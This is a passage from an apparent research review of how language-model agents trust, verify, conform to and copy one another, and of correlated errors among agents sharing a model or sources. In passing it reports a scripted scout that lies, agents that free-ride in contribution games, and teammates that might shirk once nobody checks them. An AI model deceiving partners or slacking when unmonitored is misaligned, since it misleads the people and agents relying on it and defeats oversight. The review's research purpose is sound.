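When D was always right, the four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4-mini cut them by about 40%, but Chen reports this drop as statistically significant in one place and not in another. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. The capable models' behavior in this game no longer fits the claim in *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) that language-model agents treat all incoming messages alike.

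But these counts include checks on every teammate. In the memoryless games, only about 7% of GPT-5.1's checks and 3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's were on D's puzzle, so nearly all the checks they dropped had been on copies of themselves. They had learned to trust the team as a whole. One Opus agent cited "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern" in earlier games as its reason for not checking.

### After a failure

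A single failure by D in the first game made Opus and GPT-5.1 check more than they did when D was always right, but less than they did without memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as it did without memory, while Sonnet checked no more than it did when D was always right. The share of checks aimed at D rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stayed at about a quarter for Opus and Sonnet.

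Chen then had D fail twice and varied only the timing. In the games D got right, 57% of Sonnet's checks were of D's puzzle when the failures came in games 1 and 2, and 24% when they came in games 1 and 5, the same share as after a single failure. For Opus, the shares were 53% and 37%. Consecutive failures therefore directed more of the checks to D but hardly changed the total, which was 2.1 to 2.3 per game for both models on both schedules.

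An agent that only counted D's failures would treat the two schedules almost the same. If it started with no view of D's reliability, it would put the chance of another failure at 42% on average after clustered failures and 39% after spread ones. Chen's explanation is that agents carry their trust forward as a compressed story. Two failures in a row fit the story that D is unreliable, but two failures separated by three successes don't suggest a simple story.

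The pattern is less clear when the failures come later. When D failed in games 4 and 5, Opus aimed 27% of its checks at D, a smaller share than when the failures were spread out, although that average includes the three games before the first failure. In the last three games of a run, Opus still suspected D less if the two failures had followed a good start than if they had come first, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected it more. These differences between models are tentative because Chen ran each schedule of failures only ten times per model, and the condition with a flawless D only five times.

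### Why the heaviest verifier scored worst

GPT-5.1 had the highest score in every condition and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest. In the games with a fallible D, Flash's agents made three times as many checks as GPT-5.1's and survived 44% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-5.1's. Of the deaths among Flash's agents, 99% came in rounds when nobody volunteered.

Under the rules, a check uses up a round as well as a coin. Suppose an agent with four coins doubts only D's answer and expects nobody else to volunteer in this round. If D is wrong with probability *q*, volunteering at once is worth 4(1 − *q*) coins on average. Checking first leaves the agent with 3 coins and a one-in-four chance of elimination for inaction, so it is worth 2.25 coins on average. Checking is the better choice only if *q* is above 44%. Without the risk of elimination, it would be better whenever *q* was above 25%.

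The penalty for inaction accounts for a little under half of the gap between Flash and GPT-5.1. Across the schedules with failures, Flash averaged 0.91 coins and GPT-5.1 averaged 2.90. If Flash's agents had survived as often as GPT-5.1's but bought the same number of checks as they did, they would have averaged about 1.8, still the lowest score. The rest of the gap comes from the price of the checks.

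Flash's passwords were also more reliable. By a rough calculation, 2% of its submissions killed the volunteer, compared with 9% of GPT-5.1's. Flash might have done much better if a wrong password had killed the whole team and delay had been harmless. Chen concludes that forcing agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy, and the experiment supports this for settings where delay does real damage.

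The ranking between the two extremes depended on D's record. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost matched GPT-5.1 when D was always right but scored only 1.9 when D failed twice, either at the start or in games 1 and 5. Sonnet scored 2.7 in both cases.

The puzzles involve only one- and two-digit numbers, so a check is quick and rarely gives the wrong result. Checking a research claim takes far more work and can miss an error.

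### When a check is worth its price

Chen's baseline shows whether a model checks less than it did without memory, but not whether it checks the right amount. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) wrote 324 scenarios in which the right amount is known, because the prompt states the probabilities and costs needed to calculate the exact expected cost of every choice. In each scenario, a model makes three decisions about relying on, testing, helping or replacing imperfect partners. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three steps in 97% of scenarios, while the other six models did so in 57% to 82%.

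Many of the models' mistakes were needless tests. In 32 scenarios no test was worth its price, yet Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 needless tests in total, 61 of which could not have improved the decision. In one case, every model except GPT-5.6 Sol paid 0.30 for a test that reduced expected losses by 0.046.

Skipping a useful test was less common. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this most often, in 8 of the 42 scenarios where a test was worthwhile. People in Kübler and Weizsäcker's experiment also bought too much evidence, but their purchases could help later participants, whereas a needless test here benefits nobody.

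A model can buy useful audits and still miss evidence it could get from ordinary work. In seven pairs of matched scenarios, Sonnet 5 bought a worthwhile audit every time one was offered. The other scenario in each pair had no audit, but Sonnet 5 could have learned about a partner by relying on that partner alone for one round, at a slightly higher immediate cost. It chose the option with the lower immediate cost all seven times.

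Misjudging partners was only part of the problem. When Chu and Huang gave the models the exact probabilities of each partner's condition in some scenarios, Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones.

### One lying scout and one decisive fact

Chu and Huang's prompts describe how partners can fail, but Anthropic tested Claude models without such a warning. A listener made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so lies eventually contradicted honest reports.

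The listeners became less accurate as the scout lied more often. Claude Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while accuracy among the Sonnet models fell as low as 62%. Anthropic compared the listeners with a policy of trusting everyone and a policy of ignoring a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second.

In another test, groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own, and these were decisive for the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. *Systematic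 Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that comparing groups with a fully informed agent separates failures of interaction from failures of reasoning. The groups could have worked out the answer if their members had shared and believed the right facts.

Human groups have similar trouble. A 2012 meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that they spend more time on facts everyone knows than on facts only one member knows, and are less likely to find the right answer when the facts are split among members in this way.

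Anthropic argues that making models generally more or less sceptical would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. A listener that believes the lying scout is too trusting, while a group that dismisses one member's decisive fact is not trusting enough. If agents discarded any report that most of the others did not support, they would reject the scout's lie but also lose the decisive fact. To do well on both tests, a model has to distinguish a report that other evidence contradicts from one that nobody else can confirm.

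This is an argument rather than an experimental result, because Anthropic did not vary any one model's scepticism. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so a more capable model can improve on both at once.

### Resisting errors and accepting corrections

Other researchers have tried to use prompts to change how readily models defer to peers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions alone, then answer again after seeing answers from six invented peers. The models abandoned 63% of their correct answers when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, and corrected 52% of their wrong answers when all six were right.

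Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. In a mixed group, models abandoned 16% of their correct answers and corrected 33% of their wrong ones. Unanimous wrong peers raised the first figure by 47 percentage points, while unanimous correct peers raised the second by only 19. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the mixed group already favoured the right answer. Three of its members gave that answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, which left less for unanimous correct peers to add. The questions that models got wrong at first were also likely to be harder.

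Models also vary widely around this average. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time, whether those peers were right or wrong. Gemma-2-9B deferred much less often, abandoning 18% of its correct answers and correcting only 5% of its wrong ones.

Some of this conformity may have little to do with trust in peers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers after seeing an unattributed statement that gave a wrong answer, compared with 10.3% when they were asked again without the statement.

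Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 larger open models to see whether prompts that make models harder to mislead also make them harder to correct. Resistance is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when unanimous peers are wrong, and receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when unanimous peers are right. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the most effective published prompt for reducing conformity raised resistance by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. Hussain and Nielbo's own prompt, which told models to change an answer only for a reason they could name, raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7. On each of three tests, the results for five conformity-reducing prompts and for no prompt fell close to a single line, with receptivity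 falling as resistance rose.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how good the peers are. Let *a* be the model's accuracy when it answers alone and *s* the chance that unanimous peers are right, and suppose that *s* is the same whether or not the model is right. A prompt that makes the model more resistant raises its overall accuracy if

*a*(1 − *s*) × gain in resistance > (1 − *a*)*s* × loss in receptivity.

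If a model is right 75% of the time on its own, the most effective published prompt improves its accuracy only when peers who all agree are right less than about 61% of the time. If those peers are right more often, the prompt makes the model less accurate.

Reasoning before answering sometimes avoided the trade-off between resistance and receptivity. In subjects such as mathematics, where models could derive the answer, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Neither changed detectably in subjects that depend on recall. Deriving an answer is a form of verifying because it gives the model evidence that does not come from its peers, whereas the other prompts only change how readily the model defers. Hussain and Nielbo grouped the subjects this way after seeing a similar pattern across their tests, so the finding needs confirmation on new questions.

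Qu and colleagues had less success with reasoning. When their peers all gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 37% of their correct answers with reasoning, compared with 64% without it, but reasoning also made them less likely to accept corrections. The models in this study were smaller and wrote out their reasoning before they saw their peers' answers, so they may have stuck to an early mistake.

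Hiding what other agents concluded involves a similar trade-off. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), language models had to assign responsibility for failures in multi-agent systems. Hiding an upstream agent's suggestion from them raised accuracy by 41.2 points, but lowered it by 14.7 points when the suggestion was right.

A peer's track record could help a model decide when to defer. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models a record of five past rounds in which one peer was always right and another always wrong, and trained them to answer with the peers' help. When they then swapped the peers' roles, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B on mathematics fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% if it could read the peers' reasoning. A model that relied on the record should have done much worse, so Qwen was mostly judging the current answers.

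Even untrained models did better when they had to assess the peers from the record alone before seeing the new question. Chen's agents had a summary of past games, which may have helped them in the same way.

### Partners that do not react

In nearly all these tests, the researchers fixed how reliable the partners would be, so a partner does not become less reliable when a model stops checking it. Chen's D is just as accurate when nobody checks it as when everyone does, and Anthropic's scout lies at the same rate whatever the listener believes. Partners in Chu and Huang's scenarios can improve with help, but only according to rules set in advance.

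In a population of agents, less checking could make everyone's information worse, as it does in Rogers' model. A partner might also put in less effort once nobody is checking, a problem that *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) studies. When D was always right, GPT-5.1's agents checked D's puzzle about 0.06 times per game. By the audit rule given earlier, a self-interested teammate would then do its work only if the penalty for getting caught were at least about 17 times the benefit of skipping it. For Opus, which checked D about 0.16 times per game, the penalty would have to be about six times the benefit.

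Chen's agents did respond to one another's checks. Even without memory, they began with the first two puzzles and moved on once those had endorsements. In *The Troy Moment* (2026), groups of live coding agents shared a message board. After one agent diagnosed a fault in a particular line, others usually inspected the code or the test before they endorsed the diagnosis or changed course. But opening a file takes few tokens, so these agents might have checked much less if verifying a diagnosis had taken as much work as making it.

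## Language models choosing between their own search and copying

Most of those tests gave an agent partners of fixed reliability. Jha and colleagues instead studied populations of language models in which every member could search or copy, so the supply of good options to copy depended on how many searched.

### One budget for searching, copying and acting

Each agent in these experiments works on its own tasks and earns rewards only from those. In every round it gets a fixed allowance of tokens. It can try to find a better option, observe a peer or do neither, and then it picks an option it knows and uses it. All of these steps use tokens from the same allowance, and the number used for copying isn't fixed. An agent that reasons at length about whom to copy may have too few tokens left to act.

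The main comparison is at matched cost, meaning that both populations have spent the same total number of tokens. If *J*(*C*) is a population's average performance once its members have together spent *C* tokens, the advantage of being able to copy is

Δ*J*(*C*) = *J*_social(*C*) − *J*_solo(*C*).

The total includes the search behind every copied discovery. Whoever makes the discovery does that search once, and copiers use resources only to acquire and apply the result.

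Reward per token is a simpler measure, but it can mislead. Jha and colleagues give the example of two students. One studies alone and scores 80% after five hours and 82% after ten. The other learns from a friend and stops after five hours with a score of 80%. The second student's score per hour is almost twice as high, even though both had reached 80% after five hours.

### Ten agents and 25 options

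The first experiment used a "bandit", a standard test in which an agent repeatedly picks from options with unknown average payoffs. Ten agents played 100 rounds with 25 options, and each agent had 4,096 tokens per round. Before picking, an agent in a social population could look up one peer's previous choice and its payoff.

A simple algorithm benefited from observing peers. It favours options that have given high rewards so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and uses the same rule to decide whether to consult a peer. Over 100 rounds it earned 25.7 units more per agent than a version that could not observe peers, mainly because it found good options sooner.

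The three language models did not clearly benefit. The table shows how the social populations compared with solo populations of the same model, with standard errors in the last column:

| Model | Total reward | Reward per token | Reward per round at matched cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +1.5% | −30% | +0.14 ± 0.33 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +4.0% | −42% | +0.37 ± 0.34 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −20.7% | −52% | −1.24 ± 0.45 |

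After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token was statistically significant. Qwen and Ministral earned about as much reward as they did alone but tended to use more tokens.

When GPT-OSS's agents used a copied option and had also found one themselves, the copied one was better 93% of the time, so poor choices of what to copy do not explain the model's result. But the population soon crowded onto a few options and stopped trying the rest. Given how the researchers drew the payoffs, the best of the 25 options yields about 3.8 units a round on average and the second best about 2.8. A population that settles on the second best therefore loses about a quarter of the possible reward in every later round.

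Qwen's agents often ran out of tokens before choosing, and completed only 81% of their rounds, compared with 98% when they played alone.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports a similar failure to explore when agents choose whom to rely on. Over 50 rounds, an agent repeatedly delegated a task to one of two peers. The language models usually committed to one peer within the first few rounds, and in many runs it was the worse one.

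### Two attempted repairs

Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems, applying each change to both social and solo populations. The first change reserved half of each agent's tokens for acting. This raised the round completion rate of Qwen's social agents by almost 20 percentage points. Qwen and Ministral then did slightly better with peers than without, but GPT-OSS still did worse.

The second change, meant to increase exploration, blocked observation in a random 15% of cases and made the agent pick an option it had neither tried nor seen. GPT-OSS's social agents then used a wider range of options, but again had no reliable advantage over solo agents. For Ministral, forced search helped solo agents more, raising their reward by 1.03 units a round, compared with 0.33 for social agents. It also worsened the token problem, reducing the share of rounds that Ministral's agents completed by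 12 percentage points in social populations and 4 in solo ones.

Less exploration does not always reduce reward. In a variant with an effectively unlimited number of options, all three models made fewer discoveries of their own when they could observe peers. GPT-OSS still earned about 0.82 units more per round with peers, but the standard error was 0.47. This apparent advantage nearly disappeared when the payoffs changed every 25 rounds, and none was visible when they changed every 10.

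### Copying and revising written skills

Bandit agents can find good options but cannot improve them. In a second experiment, agents wrote and revised "skill files", which are written instructions that a model reads before it does a task. The tasks came from IFBench, where each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Populations of five agents learned for 49 rounds, and the researchers then tested their skills on 200 new examples. Differences in accuracy are in percentage points:

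| Measure | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds spent observing a peer | 36% | 8% |
| Average accuracy during learning, social minus solo | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Accuracy at matched cost, social minus solo | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| First discoveries behind the final five skills, social | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| First discoveries behind the final five skills, solo | 4.8 | 5.0 |

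GLM's social agents improved sooner, but its solo agents had largely caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social agents used fewer learning tokens partly because of the experiment's design. Each new revision had to be scored on 100 training examples, while a copied skill came with its score.

Agents built on one another's work. In the final round, 83% of GPT-OSS's skills and 57% of GLM's had a history in which one agent copied another's revision, and then that agent or another revised it again. But these chains began from very few first revisions. In a typical GPT-OSS population, all five skills descended from a single one, so a flaw in it could have reached every agent.

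GLM mostly observed peers early, which suggested that early copying might explain its faster start. To test this, the researchers gave each agent exactly four observations, either all in the first ten rounds or one in each quarter of the run. With the observations spread out, GLM's final accuracy was 2.4 points higher than under the early schedule and 3.0 points higher than that of solo agents. GPT-OSS showed a similar but statistically insignificant difference between the two schedules. Waiting gave peers time to produce something worth copying. Under the early schedule, 21% of the files that GLM's agents copied were still the original starting file, compared with 4% when observations were spread out. The accuracy differences are in final accuracy, not accuracy at matched cost.

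Simple rules for when to copy also did well. One rule chose at random between revising the agent's own skill and copying a particular peer. It used less than a quarter as many learning tokens as a search program working alone, and its final accuracy was within about a point of that program's. When both used the same number of tokens, the rule beat the program by 1.6 points with GLM (standard error 0.4). When the rule gave the agent and its four peers equal weight, each agent searched in only about one round in five. A population can therefore do well with little search, but the language models did not achieve this on their own.

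### Searching on a network

Language models may also copy too readily when they can see others' findings without giving up a turn. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) repeated a 2012 experiment by Mason and Watts in which groups of 16 people searched a map for the point with the highest payoff. Each agent ran on GPT-OSS-120B and had 15 rounds. It saw everything that it and its three neighbours had found, but copying a neighbour's point used up a round it could have spent exploring.

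The table counts a choice as copying if it falls close to a neighbour's previous choice. Ranges in the last column cover three levels of difficulty, and the human groups searched different maps:

| Agents | Copying rate | Correlation between copying and payoff | Groups that found the peak or came very close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, standard prompt | 77% | 0.25 | 25–54% |
| Language models told to start at random | 86% | 0.42 | 62–76% |
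| Two search algorithms | 74–75% | 0.87–0.90 | 91–99% |
| People | 54% | 0.69 | Not comparable |

The algorithms copied about as often as the models with the standard prompt but found the peak far more often, so the amount of copying cannot explain the difference. Some of the copying counted is only agents staying put after the whole group has gathered in one place. The algorithms differed from the models in that their copying tracked payoff more closely. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) makes a similar point about the successful strategies in the tournament described earlier.

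The models also explored very little in their first round. With the standard prompt, 7,677 of 7,680 first choices were the exact centre of the map, so 16 identical agents together learned about only one point. Adding a sentence that told them to start at random raised the average payoff by 9.4 points out of 100, more than three times the estimated difference between the best and worst network layouts.

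### Whether models respond to incentives

The experiments above did not systematically vary the cost of searching, but some games about contributing to a group have varied the stakes.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents each decide how much of a 20-point allowance to put into a common pool. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. If all seven shared one pool, a contributor got back only about 0.23 points per point, so a selfish agent should have contributed nothing. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 points on average, while Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason before answering, contributed 18.7. The later reasoning model o3-mini contributed between 9 and 13, so reasoning did not always lead to free-riding.

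This game can show whether a model is selfish, but not whether it would settle into a mixed equilibrium, because an individual never gains by contributing, however little the others contribute. In the database example, by contrast, an agent gains by verifying if nobody else does.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* varied the probability *p* that players would lose their remaining savings if their group missed a target. Six players with 40 units each had ten rounds to put 120 units into a shared pool. The group does best by contributing nothing if *p* is below one half, and by just reaching the target if *p* is above one half. Four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player, an equal share of the target, at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk.

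Several models could state which strategy paid better and changed their answer with the risk, but they contributed nearly the same amount at every risk level. When the prompt said that only the agent's own cash mattered, most models contributed far less at zero risk. Under that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk, about 8 units, to contributing the full share of 20 at high risk.

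The models responded more to one another. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 10.5 units when grouped with five copies of Grok 4.20, which contributed heavily. A mixed equilibrium requires each agent to do less as others do more.

The volunteer's dilemma gives a closer comparison, because theory predicts how the share of volunteers should change with the cost of volunteering. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven families of small open models at several stages of training. Fully trained models volunteered 46% of the time when volunteering cost an eighth of the benefit, and 34% of the time when it cost seven eighths. This drop is in the predicted direction, but it is much smaller than the fall from 65% to 6% that Diekmann's formula predicts for a single game with three players.

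Repetition may partly explain why the share of rounds in which each model volunteered stayed flat as the cost changed. The games lasted 200 rounds, and the prompt gave a 99% chance of another round each time. Three players who took turns would each volunteer a third of the time whatever the cost, so a flat share does not prove that the models ignored their incentives.

In a mixed equilibrium, a player's odds of making each choice depend, oddly, on the opponent's payoffs and not on its own. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this with a two-player game in which one player's prize for a certain choice rises while the other player's prizes stay the same. At equilibrium, the player whose prize rises should still make that choice half the time. When the prize was large, all six models made that choice at least 95% of the time if they reasoned first. In an earlier experiment, 96% of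 people made the same choice.

Foster also told models to choose between two options with stated probabilities. None could do so reliably without a random number generator. An agent told to verify 1% of claims might therefore never verify any.

A population can still come close to the equilibrium share when no individual randomises well. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) describes an experiment by Takata and colleagues in which 20 language-model agents chose whether to visit a bar that was unpleasant when crowded. Attendance hovered slightly above capacity. But a share can match the equilibrium by accident. In one version of Foster's game, the models almost always picked whichever option came first in the prompt. Because each option came first in half the prompts, the combined share was the 50% expected at equilibrium, though the models were not randomising.

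### When users copy the agents that earn most

If the agents do not adjust, their users might switch to whichever agents get the highest payoffs. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this for 512 users. Three language models, told to be either selfish or public-spirited, wrote strategies for three group games, and users tended to copy the model and instruction of peers with higher payoffs.

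On a scale from 0% (the worst possible group outcome) to 100% (the best), populations that played in groups of four ended up at 57% to 91%, depending on the game. Those that played in groups of 64 ended up at 4% to 23%, and nearly all their strategies were selfish. The researchers programmed the imitation, so the result shows which strategies would spread through such copying, not which ones language models would choose to copy.

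*Cooperation Without Adaptation* found that a larger population could help. Imitation favoured the model that contributed least when the population was a single group of six, but it favoured a model that contributed an equal share when groups of six formed at random from a larger population, at least at moderate and high risk. This is compatible with the result from Willis and colleagues, who enlarged the group playing each game rather than the population it came from.

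### How far this matches Rogers' prediction

Jha and colleagues found no clear advantage from copying in any of their five matched-cost comparisons between language models with and without peers, which is consistent with Rogers' paradox. Copying also tended to reduce independent search.

These results fit Rogers' paradox only loosely, because the paradox needs a changing world and payoffs in the main bandit experiment never changed. The simple algorithm did gain from its peers in that experiment, so the models missed an available benefit. Copying also takes little effort in Rogers' model, whereas some of these agents used so many tokens deciding whether to copy that they failed to act. If GPT-OSS-20B's agents really did worse with peers than without, they were not at Rogers' equilibrium either, since they could have gained by ignoring one another.

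The lack of a clear difference also does not show that the populations did equally well. With eight populations in each condition, the bandit experiment could reliably detect a difference for Qwen only if it was at least about 1.1 units a round, more than half of what Qwen's solo agents earned.

A proper test would charge agents a fixed fee for searching, vary the fee between runs, and observe whether the share of searchers changes. Without a fixed fee, the cost would depend on how long each agent reasons. Rogers' model predicts a large effect. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of verifying to a quarter raised the share of verifiers from 11% to 78%. The researchers could also replace some agents with scripted searchers to see whether the others search less as the number of searchers grows.

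The share could move as predicted for the wrong reason, so the test should also check that no agent could gain by switching. The forced-search experiment comes close to this, but it changed every agent's behaviour. Making a single agent search more often than it would choose to, while the others behave as before, would show whether that agent had been searching too little.

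## Agents that share a model or a source

Jha and colleagues built each population from copies of one model, as did most of the other researchers who studied groups of language models. Theories of verifying and deferring usually assume that agents in the same position can choose differently and that each makes its own mistakes, but copies of one model may make the same choices and the same mistakes.

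### Copies that choose alike

In the database example, each of the hundred agents reruns the analysis with a probability of 0.7%. If they choose independently, at least one of them reruns it about half the time. If they are copies that always make the same choice, all hundred rerun it 0.7% of the time and none do the other 99.3%. The average loss then rises from 1 unit to 1.99, barely better than if no agent ever verified. Such copies also cannot reach the arrangement with the lowest average loss, in which one agent verifies and ninety-nine defer.

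Anthropic's August 2026 study gives examples of how alike copies can be. In the game-building experiment described earlier, 18 of the 30 agents chose the branch name "mvp-game-loop", although almost any name would have worked. Two agents picked at random therefore had at least a 35% chance of sharing a name. In another experiment, each agent could build anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws realistic images, or a compiler that can compile itself. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by defecting, the agents all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards. Other agents had to share a job queue with no means of coordinating, and in one run they sent 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

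Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents that face the same situation to behave much more alike than people would. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 16 language models by asking them to name a city, a letter or some other item. In one version, participants were rewarded for answering differently from a partner. Two people gave the same answer 3.5% of the time, and two copies of a model did so 27% of the time. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but copies that reason alike can pick the same obscure answer. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

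Randomising would keep the copies from always making the same choice, but language models do it badly. Many of the models Foster tested worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for one option anyway, a pattern that *Failure to Mix* (2025) also reports. When Foster showed models a record of their own past choices and told them to choose each of two options half the time, five of the six switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, far more often than random choice would. Copies that began with the same option would alternate in step.

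### What several checks are worth

Even when several agents verify a claim, their checks add little if they tend to make the same mistakes. Let *n* be the number of checks and *r* the correlation between the errors of any two of them, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each error has variance *v*, the average of the *n* errors has variance

(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

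The average of *m* independent errors has variance *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent checks:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten checks with *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent checks. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

The effective number describes the uncertainty of an average, so it does not by itself give the accuracy of a vote. Suppose nine verifiers are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2% of the time. Now suppose that half the time they all rely on the same piece of evidence, which misleads all of them or none, and that they otherwise err independently. In that case *r* is 0.5 and the majority is wrong 11% of the time. The majority is still more accurate than a single verifier, but a unanimous vote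 is much weaker evidence than it would be if the errors were independent, because all nine are wrong together about one time in ten instead of one time in two million. An agent that treats correlated votes as independent is making an error called correlation neglect.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different developers may not make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines the answers that 71 models gave to one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models gave to another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, but so did more accurate models, even if they had different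 developers and designs.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models that chose the better of two responses to a prompt. The first Hossain row in the table counts each of five small open models twice, once for each of two prompting styles:

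| Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Those six and the five open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.19 | 3.8 |

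Among the six leading models, those from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the three Gemini models. A leading model and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07.

Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, because accurate models will all appear wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose two models each misjudge 5% of items, independently of each other, and the key is wrong on 4%. Their measured errors would then correlate at about 0.4. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the key hardly changed the correlation among the small open models, but those models make so many errors that a few wrong labels matter less. Ambiguous questions may have a similar effect. On three such datasets, Kohli reports between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for people, so human judgments are not independent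 either.

How much a group of models adds also depends on the measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes when each answer counted as right or wrong. When the aim was to reproduce how human opinion divided on each item, the same models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people.

Agreement between models can still be good evidence in some fields. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never all agreed on a wrong answer in 530 mathematics problems, but they did on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions, usually because they shared a convention. In one case, all four gave the energy released per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. A fifth model with the same convention would have added another vote for the wrong answer.

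### Agents that read the same documents

Agents can also become alike because they read the same things. *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, by Zichen Song, describes a study for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations in which language-model agents traded cryptocurrencies on historical data. The agents saw the same prices, followed the same risk limits, and could not communicate. Each also retrieved documents, and Song varied the fraction that they had in common.

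As that fraction rose from zero to one, the average correlation between two agents' trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. If their errors were correlated to the same degree, ten agents would be equivalent to about seven independent ones when the fraction was zero and about two when it was one. The agents' combined positions also became more volatile, while average profit did not consistently improve. The result shows that agents with shared documents can make similar trades without seeing one another's choices, so isolating agents, as Banerjee proposed, is not enough if they all search the same database. It doesn't show that these agents were wrong more often, because Song measured trades rather than errors.

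### When groups amplify a shared leaning

Once copies of a model can see one another's choices, a slight bias they share may grow or even reverse. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied this with a naming game. Two agents at a time each pick one of two words and gain points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The researchers measured how likely four language models were to pick each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate populations of copies.

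A single agent's first choice often did not predict the population's final choice. Groups of 24 sometimes exaggerated an individual preference, developed one where individuals had none, or settled on the word that individuals preferred less. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended towards "gay".

Chance also mattered less in larger groups. A few early choices can lead a small group to agree on either word, but in a large group these chance differences average out, and above some threshold every population that reaches agreement settles on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Separate large populations of the same model may therefore all reach the same conclusion even if single agents vary, and a test on ten agents may not predict what a thousand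 will do. But these agents gained by choosing the same word, and neither word was correct, whereas an agent deciding whether to verify may gain by doing the opposite of the others.

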